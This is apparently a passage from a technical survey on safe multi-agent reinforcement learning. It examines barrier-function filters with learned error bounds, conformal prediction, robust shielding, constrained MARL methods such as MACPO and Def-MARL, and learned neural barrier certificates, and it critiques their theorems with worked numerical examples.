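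The same software lets the user accept a small risk. It permits an action if the probability of a later violation is at most a threshold $\delta$, assuming that the agents behave as safely as possible afterwards. Learning agents do not behave that way and may take another risky action at the next step. The threshold limits only the risk of each decision, so a bound for the whole episode needs a separate calculation.

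## High-probability guarantees with a learned model

When a filter estimates its model from data, the model is slightly wrong. A proof can still apply to the real system if the error has a known bound and the filter allows for errors up to that bound. Because the bound comes from data, both the bound and the guarantee hold only with some probability.

### What model error does to a barrier

Let $\dot h_m$ be the rate at which the model predicts the safety margin to change, and suppose the true rate $\dot h$ can be lower by at most $\varepsilon$. A filter that enforces $\dot h_m\ge-\alpha h$ then ensures only

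$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha h-\varepsilon\ =\ -\alpha\Big(h+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big).$$

The shifted margin $h+\varepsilon/\alpha$ has the same derivative as $h$, so it satisfies the ordinary barrier condition and stays nonnegative. The filter therefore keeps the system in the larger set $h\ge-\varepsilon/\alpha$, provided it also finds a solution in the added strip. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ m/s and $\alpha=1$ per second, vehicles can come 0.2 m closer than the constraint allows. Raising $\alpha$ to 4 would reduce this distance to 0.05 m, but the filter would intervene later and brake harder.

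Adding the error to the condition restores the original set. If the filter enforces

$$\dot h_m\ \ge\ -\alpha h+\varepsilon ,$$

then $\dot h\ge\dot h_m-\varepsilon\ge-\alpha h$, and the usual proof applies. But the filter now demands more of the vehicle. For the car behind a stopped obstacle, with $h=d-v^2/(2b)$, full braking keeps the predicted margin constant and can do no better. The tightened condition therefore has a solution only where $h\ge\varepsilon/\alpha$.

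If the brakes slow the car by $\Delta$ less than the model predicts, the error under full braking is $v\Delta/b$. At 10 m/s with $b=6$ m/s², a shortfall of 0.12 m/s² gives $\varepsilon=0.2$ m/s and excludes the last 0.2 m of margin. A wet road that halves the braking gives $\varepsilon=5$ m/s, so the filter needs a margin of at least 5 m. Even that is too little, because a car that begins full braking with a 5 m margin is 13.3 m from the obstacle and needs 16.7 m to stop.

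For errors this large, the designer has to change $h$ as well as the condition. If the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s² on any road, then $h=d-v^2/(2\cdot 3)$ never decreases under full braking. However, the car must then keep twice the gap it needs on dry roads.

### Error bands from measurements

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues obtain such a bound by splitting the dynamics into a known and an unknown part. In Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, the next state is

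$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k)+g(x_k)u_k+d(x_k),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are known and $d$ is not. After each step, the computer subtracts the known part from the observed next state, which gives a noisy measurement of $d$ at the state just visited.

A Gaussian process turns these measurements into an error band. It treats the values of $d$ at any finite set of states as jointly normally distributed and uses a kernel to describe how strongly two values are related. A common kernel is

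$$\kappa(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2l^2}\Big),$$

in which $\sigma_f$ is the typical size of $d$ and $l$ the distance over which it changes appreciably. From the data, the process computes a mean $\mu_d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_d(x)$ for every state. With $k_\delta=2$, the band

$$|d(x)-\mu_d(x)|\ \le\ k_\delta\,\sigma_d(x)$$

contains the true value with a probability of about 95 percent.

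Suppose a car's acceleration differs from the model by an unknown amount that depends on speed, with prior standard deviation $\sigma_f=0.5$ m/s², length scale $l=2$ m/s and measurement noise of 0.1 m/s². Before any data, the two-standard-deviation band is ±1 m/s² at every speed. One measurement at 10 m/s narrows the band to ±0.2 m/s² at that speed and ±0.8 m/s² at 12 m/s, but it is still ±1 m/s² at 16 m/s. A safety filter that uses this band therefore permits more aggressive actions only near speeds the car has already driven at.

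The band is reliable only if the kernel is right. If $l$ is too large, the process treats distant measurements as informative and gives a narrow band where the car has never been. The formula also assumes that the unknown part $d$ does not change over time and that the noise is independent and Gaussian. An occasional sensor failure violates the noise assumption.

The 95 percent applies to a single state, whereas a forward invariance proof needs the band to hold at every state that the vehicles visit. A stricter approach treats $d$ as a fixed function and requires the designer to know in advance a limit on its norm in the kernel's function space. This norm measures how irregular $d$ is. A wider band $\mu_d\pm\beta\sigma_d$ then holds with probability $1-\delta$ at all states and after all updates at once. *ActSafe* (2024) uses bands of this kind to expand an initial set of safe policies. In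 its bound, the remaining uncertainty about these policies shrinks with the number of episodes $N$ in proportion to $\beta\sqrt{\gamma_N/N}$, where $\gamma_N$ measures how much $N$ episodes can reveal about a function with this kernel.

### A learning agent with a Gaussian-process filter

The 2019 method of Cheng and colleagues, called RL-CBF, places a filter with such a band behind a single learning agent. It uses linear barrier functions $h(x)=p^\top x+q$ and looks for the smallest correction to the nominal action that satisfies

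$$p^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u+\mu_d(x)\big)+q-k_\delta|p|^\top\sigma_d(x)\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)h(x)-\zeta ,$$

where $|p|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $p$. The term with $\sigma_d$ is the tightening. The slack $\zeta\ge0$ keeps the problem solvable when the actuators are too weak, and a penalty factor of about $10^{12}$ keeps it at zero whenever possible.

Their Theorem 2 guarantees that the safe set is forward invariant with probability $1-\delta$ if the filter never needs slack. If the filter needs at most $\zeta_{\max}$ of slack throughout the larger set $h\ge-\zeta_{\max}/\lambda$, then that set is forward invariant with the same probability. With $\lambda=0.1$, a slack of 1 cm per step can add up to a violation of 10 cm. Like other filter theorems, this one holds for any learning algorithm. But its proof requires the confidence band to hold at every state of the trajectory,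 so $k_\delta=2$ does not give 95 percent safety for a whole episode.

RL-CBF also uses the filter to guide learning. A second network learns the sum of all earlier corrections and adds it to the policy's action, so the next update starts from the actions the agent took. An error in this network does not affect safety, since the current filter still checks the combined action.

Both experiments were simulations. In one, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright while the model overstated its mass and length by 40 percent each. Two standard learning algorithms violated the limit severely without the filter but never with it. In early episodes the filter held the pendulum at the edge of the permitted range, and by the end of training it no longer had to intervene. The theorem does not quite cover this test, because $d$ depends only on the state, while the model's error here depends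 on the action. The torque moves the real pendulum 2.7 times as strongly as the model predicts.

In the other experiment, the fourth of five cars in a line learned to save fuel while staying at least 2 m from its neighbors. The car's model omitted the drag on its own motion and described the neighboring drivers inaccurately, and every car's acceleration contained random noise. The car kept this distance in every episode with the filter, while almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. Only one car learned. Cheng and colleagues also assume that a valid safe set is available, though they call computing one nontrivial.

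### Other agents as the unknown part

In traffic, the largest model error usually concerns what the others will do. Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties*, consider one controlled robot among several agents whose goals and rules it does not know. With distance $r$, required separation $D$ and closing speed $c$ as before, the barrier function is

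$$h=\sqrt{a_{\max}(r-D)}-c ,$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the acceleration that the robot has left after compensating for the largest relative acceleration from other causes. If the robot can accelerate at 3 m/s² and the other agent at 2 m/s², then $a_{\max}$ is 1 m/s². With 2 m to spare, the robot may close in at 1.4 m/s, compared with 2.4 m/s if the other agent could not accelerate. The proof needs $a_{\max}>0$ in every direction, which a car at rest cannot provide because it cannot move sideways.

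A Gaussian process with several outputs jointly predicts the errors in position and velocity, including their correlation. At a chosen confidence level, it gives an ellipsoid of possible errors, which the filter encloses in a box. The robot's action must satisfy the barrier condition for every error in the box. This imposes infinitely many constraints, but optimization duality reduces them to a finite number, and the problem remains a quadratic program.

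Cheng and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials with 3 to 12 other agents, about half of which ignored everyone else. With $\delta=0.05$, the robust filter had collisions in 1.5 percent of trials, compared with 15 percent for an ordinary multi-agent barrier filter. The robust filter was hardly more conservative, with an average margin of 7.4 in trials without a collision, compared with 7.3 for the ordinary filter.

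That 1.5 percent is below 5 percent does not confirm their Theorem 6, which states that safety holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof bounds the error at one step and then applies forward invariance, which needs the bound at every step. In the simulations, about 3 percent of errors lay outside the two-standard-deviation ellipsoid, so the bound fails repeatedly in a long trial. Most of these failures are harmless because no other agent is close. Cheng and colleagues also call the assumption of Gaussian errors strong and possibly invalid in general. For instance, a distribution with a single peak does not fit a driver who will turn either left or right.

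### Conformal prediction in a platoon

Conformal prediction avoids the Gaussian assumption by measuring a predictor's errors on data it was not trained on. Each of $n$ calibration cases gives a score, such as the absolute error of a predicted acceleration. The threshold $C$ is the score at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$ when the scores are sorted in increasing order. With 999 scores and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is the 990th smallest. If the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It is therefore at most $C$ with a probability of at least 99 percent, even if the predictor is poor, although $C$ will then be large.

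*Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) combines this with MARL. In the paper's simulation, two automated vehicles and five vehicles with simulated human drivers follow a lead vehicle. Each automated vehicle uses a neural network to predict the accelerations of the vehicles around it. Its filter adds a multiple of $C$ to the barrier condition, in the same place as $\varepsilon$ above. The automated vehicles also protect the human drivers behind them, for example by speeding up when one approaches too fast.

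The paper sets $\epsilon=0.01$ and concludes that the safe set is forward invariant with probability 0.99. But the threshold covers only one prediction, 0.1 seconds ahead. An episode of 1,000 steps has about ten predictions outside the bound on average, and if these misses were independent, only 0.004 percent of episodes would have none. The filter may also use slack in the constraints for the human drivers, and the constraints for the automated vehicles can require braking harder than the permitted 5 m/s².

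In one test a vehicle ahead braked at 3 m/s² for 4 seconds, and in another a human driver mistakenly accelerated at 2.5 m/s² for 4.5 seconds. The filter prevented collisions that the automated vehicles had without it. In the second test, it did so even without the conformal margin, and adding the margin improved safety only slightly, so the experiments support the barrier filter more than the margin.

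### When learning changes how others drive

Zhou and colleagues describe both test scenarios as essentially different from those used in training. A driver who accelerates by mistake is exchangeable with the calibration cases only if such mistakes are equally common in those cases. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists other causes of mismatch, including traffic density, visibility, social norms and the coupling between agents.

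Coupling matters most for a learning policy, because each update changes what the other drivers react to. Suppose a cautious policy leaves large gaps, and 99 percent of prediction errors stay below 0.5 m/s². After an update the vehicle drives closer and other drivers brake harder, so the same threshold covers only 80 percent of errors. New calibration data give a larger threshold, which makes the vehicle more cautious, and the drivers change their behavior again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem.

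One remedy is to repeat calibration and policy update until the threshold settles. In a simple model, a policy built for threshold $r$ causes errors that require the threshold $0.5+0.4r$. Starting from 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.7, 0.78 and 0.81, and converges to about 0.83. If the other agents react more strongly and the required threshold is $0.5+1.2r$, it grows without limit. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) gives conditions under which such an iteration converges. In simulations with two and three agents, its method raised the success rate by up to 9.6 percent over other conformal methods.

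Another remedy is to enlarge the threshold to account for the shift. Let $S$ be the score under the old policy and $\tilde S$ the score under the new one in the same situation. If an update can raise the score by at most $M$, then $S\le C$ implies $\tilde S\le C+M$, so the threshold $C+M$ keeps the 99 percent guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this to agents that update their safety margins. The method needs a bound on how strongly the other agents react, which calibration data from the old policy cannot provide.

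In MARL all the learners change at once, so exchangeability breaks at every update. Recalibrating restores it, but the vehicles must first drive with the new policy to collect data, and the old threshold's guarantee does not cover those drives. Gaussian processes have the same problem if $d$ includes the behavior of other learners, because $d$ then changes whenever those learners update their networks, and old measurements no longer describe it.

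### Risk per step and risk over a whole run

If each of $N$ events has a probability of at most $p$, the probability that at least one happens is at most $Np$. This union bound holds even if the events are dependent. Ten agents that train for a million steps have ten million chances to leave their error bands, so using the bound to limit the total risk to 1 percent requires a risk of at most $10^{-9}$ per agent per step.

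| Risk per agent and step | Expected errors outside the band in the run | Half-width of a Gaussian band | Fewest calibration cases for conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500,000 | 2.0 standard deviations | 19 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 2.6 | 99 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 10 | 4.9 | 999,999 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.01 | 6.1 | 999,999,999 |

The Gaussian band has to be only about three times as wide as the usual one, but the factor 6.1 relies on the normal distribution being correct for events that happen once in a billion steps. No realistic data set is enough to check this. Conformal prediction doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it requires about a billion calibration cases.

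A bound that holds at all steps at once avoids the multiplication. If $d$ is a fixed function, the wider band $\mu_d\pm\beta\sigma_d$ either contains it everywhere or does not, so the single probability $\delta$ covers every agent, step and update. Such a bound does not help with fresh randomness, such as a driver's next decision, because each step has a new random outcome that may fall outside the band.

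Conformal prediction can use the largest error in an episode as the score. The threshold then covers all steps of the next episode together, and 99 calibration episodes are enough for a risk of 1 percent. The risk still adds up over episodes. To keep the total risk at 1 percent over 1,000 episodes, each episode may have a risk of $10^{-5}$, which requires 99,999 calibration episodes.

If training has no fixed end, the episodes' shares of the permitted risk $\delta$ must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Shares of $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$ for episode $k$ sum to $\delta$ over infinitely many episodes. With shares of $\delta/k$, the sum is infinite and the number of failures can grow without limit. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) bounds every intermediate policy's failure probability by a limit that falls like $1/\sqrt t$ with the number of samples $t$. Its Theorem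 3 shows that the total number of failures then grows at most like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ samples. If the failure probability at sample $t$ were exactly $1/\sqrt t$, failures would become rarer but never stop, and the first million samples would bring about 2,000 of them.

### Shields from estimated probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each unknown transition probability in a finite model with an interval. The method simulates every action in every state many times, then uses the outcome counts to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval that contains the true probability with confidence $1-\tau$. By the union bound, all $\psi$ intervals are simultaneously correct with confidence at least $1-\psi\tau$. This is called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, meaning that the estimate is close to the truth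 with high confidence.

The shield then assumes that an adversary chooses the probabilities within the intervals. It keeps a violation budget, which starts at the permitted risk for the episode. It allows an action only if the worst-case expected budget at the next step does not exceed the current budget. For example, with a budget of 1 percent, an action might lead with a probability of at most 10 percent to a state from which the risk is at least 5 percent. That branch would use 0.5 percentage points, and the shield could give the other branch a budget of about 0.55 percent. This budget limits the risk of the entire episode, unlike Pranger and Könighofer's threshold, which limits the risk of each decision separately.

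Theorem 3 guarantees that if the intervals are correct, every policy that obeys the shield stays within the permitted risk in the real system, both during and after training. The confidence level, for example 95 percent, is the probability that all the intervals are correct, so it applies once to the whole run. The permitted risk applies to each episode separately, so violations can still add up over training.

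Counting samples cannot show that a transition is impossible. If the bounds on 1,000 transitions must all hold together with 95 percent confidence, a transition that never occurs in 1,000 samples may still have a probability of up to 1.1 percent. After 20,000 samples, the limit is 0.05 percent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability.

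The experiments covered two variants each of a media streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With few samples, the intervals in one Pacman variant were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Where a shield existed, it met the limit, and the reward rose with the number of samples. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact earned high rewards but often violated the limit with small and moderate sample sizes. Each safety figure comes from only 15 evaluation episodes, so the main evidence for the robust shield is its theorem.

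All of this concerns one agent, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave games between several agents to future work. A centrally controlled team could be treated as a single agent, but the sampling would soon become impractical. Two agents on a 10-by-10 grid with five actions each have 250,000 combinations of joint position and joint action. At 1,000 samples per combination, two agents would need 250 million samples and four would need 62.5 trillion. The sampling is also done without a shield, so it has to take place in a simulator that matches reality.

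### Why safety from the first step needs prior knowledge

A vehicle can either "go" or "wait" and has no information about either action. In one possible world, going causes a crash and waiting is safe. In another, a truck is approaching from behind, so waiting causes a crash and going is safe. Before the first step, the vehicle has no data to tell the worlds apart, so any learning algorithm must choose "go" with the same probability $q$ in both. The probability of a crash is $q$ in the first world and $1-q$ in the second. At least one of these is one half or more, so no algorithm can guarantee a crash probability below one half on this step.

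*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) calls this obstacle the "Heaven or Hell" problem and sorts methods by the knowledge they use to get around it. Some use complete knowledge of the safety constraint. Others use a known safe fallback action, and those that achieve zero violations generally also use the known margin by which the fallback stays within the limit.

A safe fallback provides a safe first action but may not allow any progress. If waiting is known to be safe, the vehicle can wait forever without learning whether it is safe to go. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a general version of this. Suppose that knowing the constraint exactly for every action in the initial safe set would not show that any other action is safe. Then an algorithm that is safe in every round, with high probability, can never leave the set. Its regret, the reward lost compared with the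 best safe choice, is at least $Tc^*$ after $T$ rounds, where $c^*$ is a fixed loss per round.

An error bound or a smoothness assumption lets the vehicle leave the initial set. Without a limit on how abruptly the margin can change, a measurement at one speed would not rule out a crash at a slightly higher one. Suppose the margin is known to fall by at most 1 m for each additional m/s. If the vehicle measures a margin of 2 m at 1 m/s, every speed up to 3 m/s is safe, and a measurement at 3 m/s may justify going faster still. The kernel of a Gaussian process serves the same purpose as this limit.

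Several methods use a known policy while their estimates are poor. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), which limits expected cost, runs a known safe policy until a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls to halfway between its true cost and the limit. If the true cost is 0.1 and the limit is 0.5, the estimate must fall to 0.3. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) switches to a cautious policy during an episode when the model becomes too uncertain. Guerrier and colleagues describe a filter that combines a Gaussian process with a backup policy that returns the system to a safe region around a point of rest.

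With several learners, the fallback must keep the whole group safe, as in the joint braking maneuver of Xu and colleagues. If the designer overestimates how well the brakes work, the vehicles may start the first episode outside the true certified set, before any data can correct the model.

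## Constraints on average cost

Constrained MARL searches for the policy with the highest reward among those whose average cost stays below a limit. This limit still permits individual crashes because it applies only to the average. The method uses neither a safety filter nor a dynamics model.

### The constrained Markov game

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, formulate the problem as a constrained Markov game. All agents share one reward $r$, while each agent $i$ has its own cost $c^i$ and limit $\xi^i$ (or several of each). The agents look for a joint policy $\pi$ that solves

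$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(x_t,u_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c^i(x_t,u_t^i)\Big]\le \xi^i\ \text{ for every } i .$$

The cost $c^i$ depends on the joint state and on agent $i$'s own action. Other agents influence it through the effect of their actions on later states. A car that runs a red light may create no cost at that step, but the disturbance may lead to costs for other cars later.

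### One update after another

Suppose two vehicles wait at a junction. The team's reward is 1 if only one goes and -5 if both go. If each vehicle improves its policy on the assumption that the other still waits, both learn to go. Gu and colleagues' algorithm, MACPO, avoids this by updating the agents one after another, in a new random order at each iteration. The first vehicle learns to go. The second then takes the first one's new policy into account, finds that going would lower the team's reward from 1 to -5, and keeps waiting.

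The calculation uses each action's advantage, which is the amount by which the action changes the expected future sum compared with the policy's usual behavior. The joint advantage of several actions equals the first agent's advantage, plus the second agent's advantage given the first action, and so on. Here the joint advantage is $1-6=-5$.

Estimates made under the old policy become unreliable when the policy changes a lot, so each agent's new policy must stay within a trust region around its old one. MACPO measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D$, which is zero for identical distributions. For a normally distributed action with fixed spread, moving the mean by $m$ standard deviations gives $D=m^2/2$.

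For the costs, Gu and colleagues state the bound

$$J^i(\pi')\ \le\ J^i(\pi)+L^i(\pi'^i)+\nu^i\sum_{h} D^{\max}(\pi^h,\pi'^h),\qquad \nu^i=\frac{4\gamma\max|A^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The surrogate $L^i$ estimates the effect of agent $i$'s new policy $\pi'^i$ from the cost advantages $A^i$ of its actions in states that the old policy visits. $D^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence over all states. Each agent may choose only policies for which the right-hand side stays below its own limit, and its trust region is small enough to keep the other agents within their limits. An agent can always keep its old policy, so every agent has a solution. According to Theorem 4.4, the expected reward never falls and every cost constraint holds at every iteration.

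### A gap in the cost bound

The bound fails when one agent changes another agent's cost. Suppose vehicle 1 is stuck in the junction and incurs a cost of 1 at the next step if vehicle 2 drives into it. Vehicle 2 does so with probability 0.1 under its old policy and 0.2 under its new one, so vehicle 1's expected cost doubles. Vehicle 1 has not changed its policy, so $L^1$ is zero. Its actions do not affect its cost, so all its advantages are zero, and so is $\nu^1$. The bound therefore implies that vehicle 1's expected cost does not rise.

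The proof applies a single-agent result to the joint policy. That result requires the advantage of the joint action, but $L^i$ contains only the advantage of agent $i$'s action. Smaller updates do not fix this mismatch, because the KL divergence shrinks with the square of a small change while the cost shrinks only in proportion to it.

The argument works if the surrogate for each cost includes the new actions of all agents. Every vehicle must then check how its own update affects every other vehicle's cost. The proof for the reward already uses joint advantages, but it also needs the current policy to satisfy the cost limits. Otherwise, keeping that policy would not be allowed. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) also uses sequential updates with cost limits and proves that they improve the reward monotonically.

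### From the theorem to the algorithm

Even with a corrected surrogate, the theorem applies only to an idealized procedure. The practical version of MACPO differs from it in several ways.

| | Theorem | Practical algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | Satisfies every cost limit | May exceed the limits |
| Advantages | Exact for all states and actions | Neural networks estimate them from samples |
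| Size of an update | Limited at every state | Limited on average over visited states |
| Cost constraint | Surrogate plus the KL term for all agents | Linear approximation of the surrogate, without the KL term |
| Input to the policy | Joint state | Local observation |

The permitted size of an update differs most. With $\gamma=0.99$ and advantages of at most 1, $\nu^i$ is 39,600. If a vehicle's expected cost is 0.1 below its limit, the KL divergences of all agents can sum to at most $2.5\cdot10^{-6}$. A single vehicle using this whole allowance could move its mean steering command by about 0.2 percent of a standard deviation per update.

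In their tests with simulated walking robots, Gu and colleagues allowed an average divergence of 0.0065 per agent, which corresponds to 11 percent of a standard deviation. At that divergence, the KL term in the bound is at least 257. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound no longer excludes any possible value.

If the approximate problem has no solution, the algorithm ignores the reward for one update and takes a step that lowers the cost. According to *SafeDiSTL* (2026), sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches prevent practical updates from guaranteeing that the constraints hold on every trajectory.

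In the walking tests, each agent controlled some of the joints of one simulated body, which had to keep away from walls or moving obstacles. MACPO started from unsafe policies, quickly brought the cost below the limit and kept it there in runs with five random seeds. The limit on discounted cost was 5 for one group of tasks, so a policy could spend five steps too close to an obstacle in every episode and still comply. The tests are evidence that MACPO reduces average cost, but they did not start from a feasible policy, which the theorem requires.

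### A penalty that adapts

MACPO has to work with a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of network weights, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it computationally expensive. Gu and colleagues therefore also propose MAPPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adapts the weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J^i-\xi^i)\}.$$

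The weight rises while the cost exceeds its limit, which makes the policy more cautious, and falls when the cost is below the limit.

This rule increases caution only after the policy has exceeded the limit. Suppose a policy complies once $\lambda$ reaches 2, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.01. The excess costs during training must then add up to 200 before $\lambda$ is large enough. Gu and colleagues give another reason for early violations: the five gradient steps in each of their updates may not solve the constrained problem accurately. Their agents soon settled below the limit, usually with more reward than agents trained with MACPO.

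The rule fails when the limit is zero, because a nonnegative cost can never fall below the limit and so $\lambda$ can never decrease. Random exploration alone causes occasional violations, and each one raises $\lambda$ permanently. The gradient of the penalty grows in proportion to $\lambda$, until a single violation in a batch can undo what the policy has learned about its task.

A very small step size prevents this growth but also stops the weight from adapting. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published code of MAPPO-Lagrangian uses $\eta=10^{-7}$. With an excess cost of 1 at each of 100,000 updates, the weight would change by only 0.01. In the paper's tests, the agents often violated the constraints when $\lambda$ started at 1, and they were safe but performed their tasks badly when it started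 at 5. Raising the step size to 0.003 made training unstable.

### Zero violations through a cost budget

Zhang and colleagues replace the penalty weight with a budget. Their method, Def-MARL, requires every constraint to hold at every step. Let $J(\pi)$ now be the cost of the task, such as travel time, and $G(\pi)$ the largest violation by any agent at any step, which is positive if some agent becomes unsafe. The epigraph form of the problem looks for the smallest budget $z$ that satisfies

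$$\min_\pi\ \max\{G(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\}\ \le\ 0 .$$

Suppose a fast policy has $J=5$ and $G=1$, and a slow one has $J=8$ and $G=-1$. With a budget of $z=6$, the maximum of $J-z$ and $G$ is 1 for the fast policy and 2 for the slow one, so neither qualifies. The smallest sufficient budget is 8, at which the slow policy qualifies. The budget is subtracted from the task cost rather than multiplied by a violation, so a large $z$ does not inflate the gradients.

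During training, the algorithm draws random budgets and trains one network to act well under each. The budget is an input to the network and shrinks at every step by the cost just incurred. After training, each agent searches for the smallest budget $z_i$ at which it expects to violate none of its own constraints, and the team uses the largest $z_i$.

Zhang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this local search gives the same budget as a central one if no two budgets lead to the same task cost. The example above breaks this assumption, because budgets of 8 and 9 both select the slow policy. The theorem also assumes the best policy for every budget and exact predictions of future violations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the safety guarantee does not hold when training only approximates these, and that their framework leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays.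 The method does not limit violations during training.

The converged policies were tested on eight simulated tasks. In the six tasks with three point-like robots, 97.9 to 99.0 percent of agents stayed safe for a whole run even without the exchange of budgets that the theorem requires, compared with 96.9 to 99.0 percent with it. A policy trained with 8 agents and tested with 512 kept 99.5 percent of them safe, which leaves two or three unsafe agents in an average run.

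A safety buffer against prediction errors made a larger difference. In one task, the largest buffer raised the share of safe agents from 93.4 to 100 percent but also raised the task cost from 0.102 to 0.127. In flight tests, three small drones crossed a narrow corridor and reached their goals in all 16 runs, and seven drones did so in all of their 9 runs.

### What a penalty weight cannot find

Adapting $\lambda$ solves the constrained problem only if some weight makes the best permitted policy optimal. The duality gap is the difference between the upper bound on reward given by the best weight and the highest reward a permitted policy can achieve. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that there is no gap for a single agent with a sufficiently general class of policies. Results of this kind usually also assume that some policy has a cost strictly below the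 limit, which is impossible if the cost is nonnegative and the limit is zero.

With several agents that randomize independently, a gap can appear. Suppose two robots carry a beam and each chooses between a steep ramp and a flat detour:

| Choice | Reward | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the ramp | 1 | 1 |
| Both take the detour | 0 | 0 |
| They choose differently | 0 | 1 |

The average energy must not exceed 0.5. If the robots could toss a shared coin, they would take the ramp together half the time and earn 0.5 on average. Without a shared coin, if both use the same probability, each can take the ramp at most 29% of the time, and they earn 0.086 on average. Unequal probabilities do not earn them more.

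The best penalty weight is 1, which gives a predicted score of 0.5. At this weight, always taking the ramp and always taking the detour score equally well, so the learning algorithm may alternate between them. Average energy use over many iterations then meets the limit, but every policy that takes the ramp exceeds it.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that the duality gap is zero for cooperating agents with different observations, using a theorem that requires a convex and compact set of strategies. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that the gap can be strictly positive in multi-agent problems and that it persists when neural networks represent the policies. Its analysis compares the optimum with the point where its algorithm converges. If agent $n$'s network can represent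 its policies with an error of at most $\epsilon_n$, the error for the joint policy is at most the sum of all $\epsilon_n$, so the bound loosens with each additional agent.

Other work bounds the violations that accumulate during learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds a single agent's regret and constraint violation with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its algorithm slightly relaxes the limit when small violations are acceptable, and otherwise tightens it to leave room for estimation errors.

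The meaning of such a bound depends on whether episodes below the limit offset those above it. If the two robots alternate between ramp and detour for 1,000 episodes, they exceed the limit by 0.5 in half of them and stay 0.5 below it in the others. The net violation is zero, but the excesses alone add up to 250. The net figure may be the right one for energy, since savings on one day can offset extra use on another, but a collision-free episode does not make up for a crash.

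### Limits that really are averages

Constrained MARL methods need much less preparation than a filter. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, they require neither known dynamics nor domain expertise, and each agent can run its policy by itself. Not needing a dynamics model matters for walking robots or robot hands, where contact forces are hard to model and nobody may have a valid barrier function.

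For some constraints, the operator wants to limit the average itself. Suppose a delivery fleet makes 1,000 trips a day and may use 2 kWh per trip on average. A trip that uses 3 kWh does no harm if others use less, and a filter that capped every trip would forbid useful detours. If consumption varies independently between trips with a standard deviation of 0.5 kWh, the daily average has a standard deviation of about 0.016 kWh, so the expected cost predicts the day's total energy use well. Limits on average congestion or waiting time work the same way.

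A filter's safety proof holds for any policy, so a fleet can use a filter to prevent collisions and a cost constraint to limit energy use. The learning algorithm must measure energy use while the filter is active, because the filter's corrections change how much energy the vehicles consume.

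## Barrier functions learned by neural networks

The filters described so far need a barrier function designed for particular vehicles. The gap minus the braking distance works for one car behind an obstacle, and the formula of Wang and colleagues works for robots that can accelerate in any direction. There is no general method for designing one for a swarm of drones with twelve state variables each and limited thrust, so researchers train a neural network to act as the barrier function. The network is only a candidate until someone shows that it satisfies the barrier condition at every relevant state, because training checks only sampled states.

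### Three terms in the loss

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, train two networks together, a barrier function $h$ and a policy. Training minimizes the loss

$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\max(0,\gamma-h)+\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\max(0,\gamma+h)+\sum_{h\ge 0}\max(0,\gamma-\dot h-\alpha h).$$

The first sum pushes $h$ above zero at states that should count as safe, and the second pushes it below zero at collisions. The third enforces the barrier condition wherever $h$ is nonnegative. The margin $\gamma$, here 0.01, makes the network satisfy each condition by slightly more than required.

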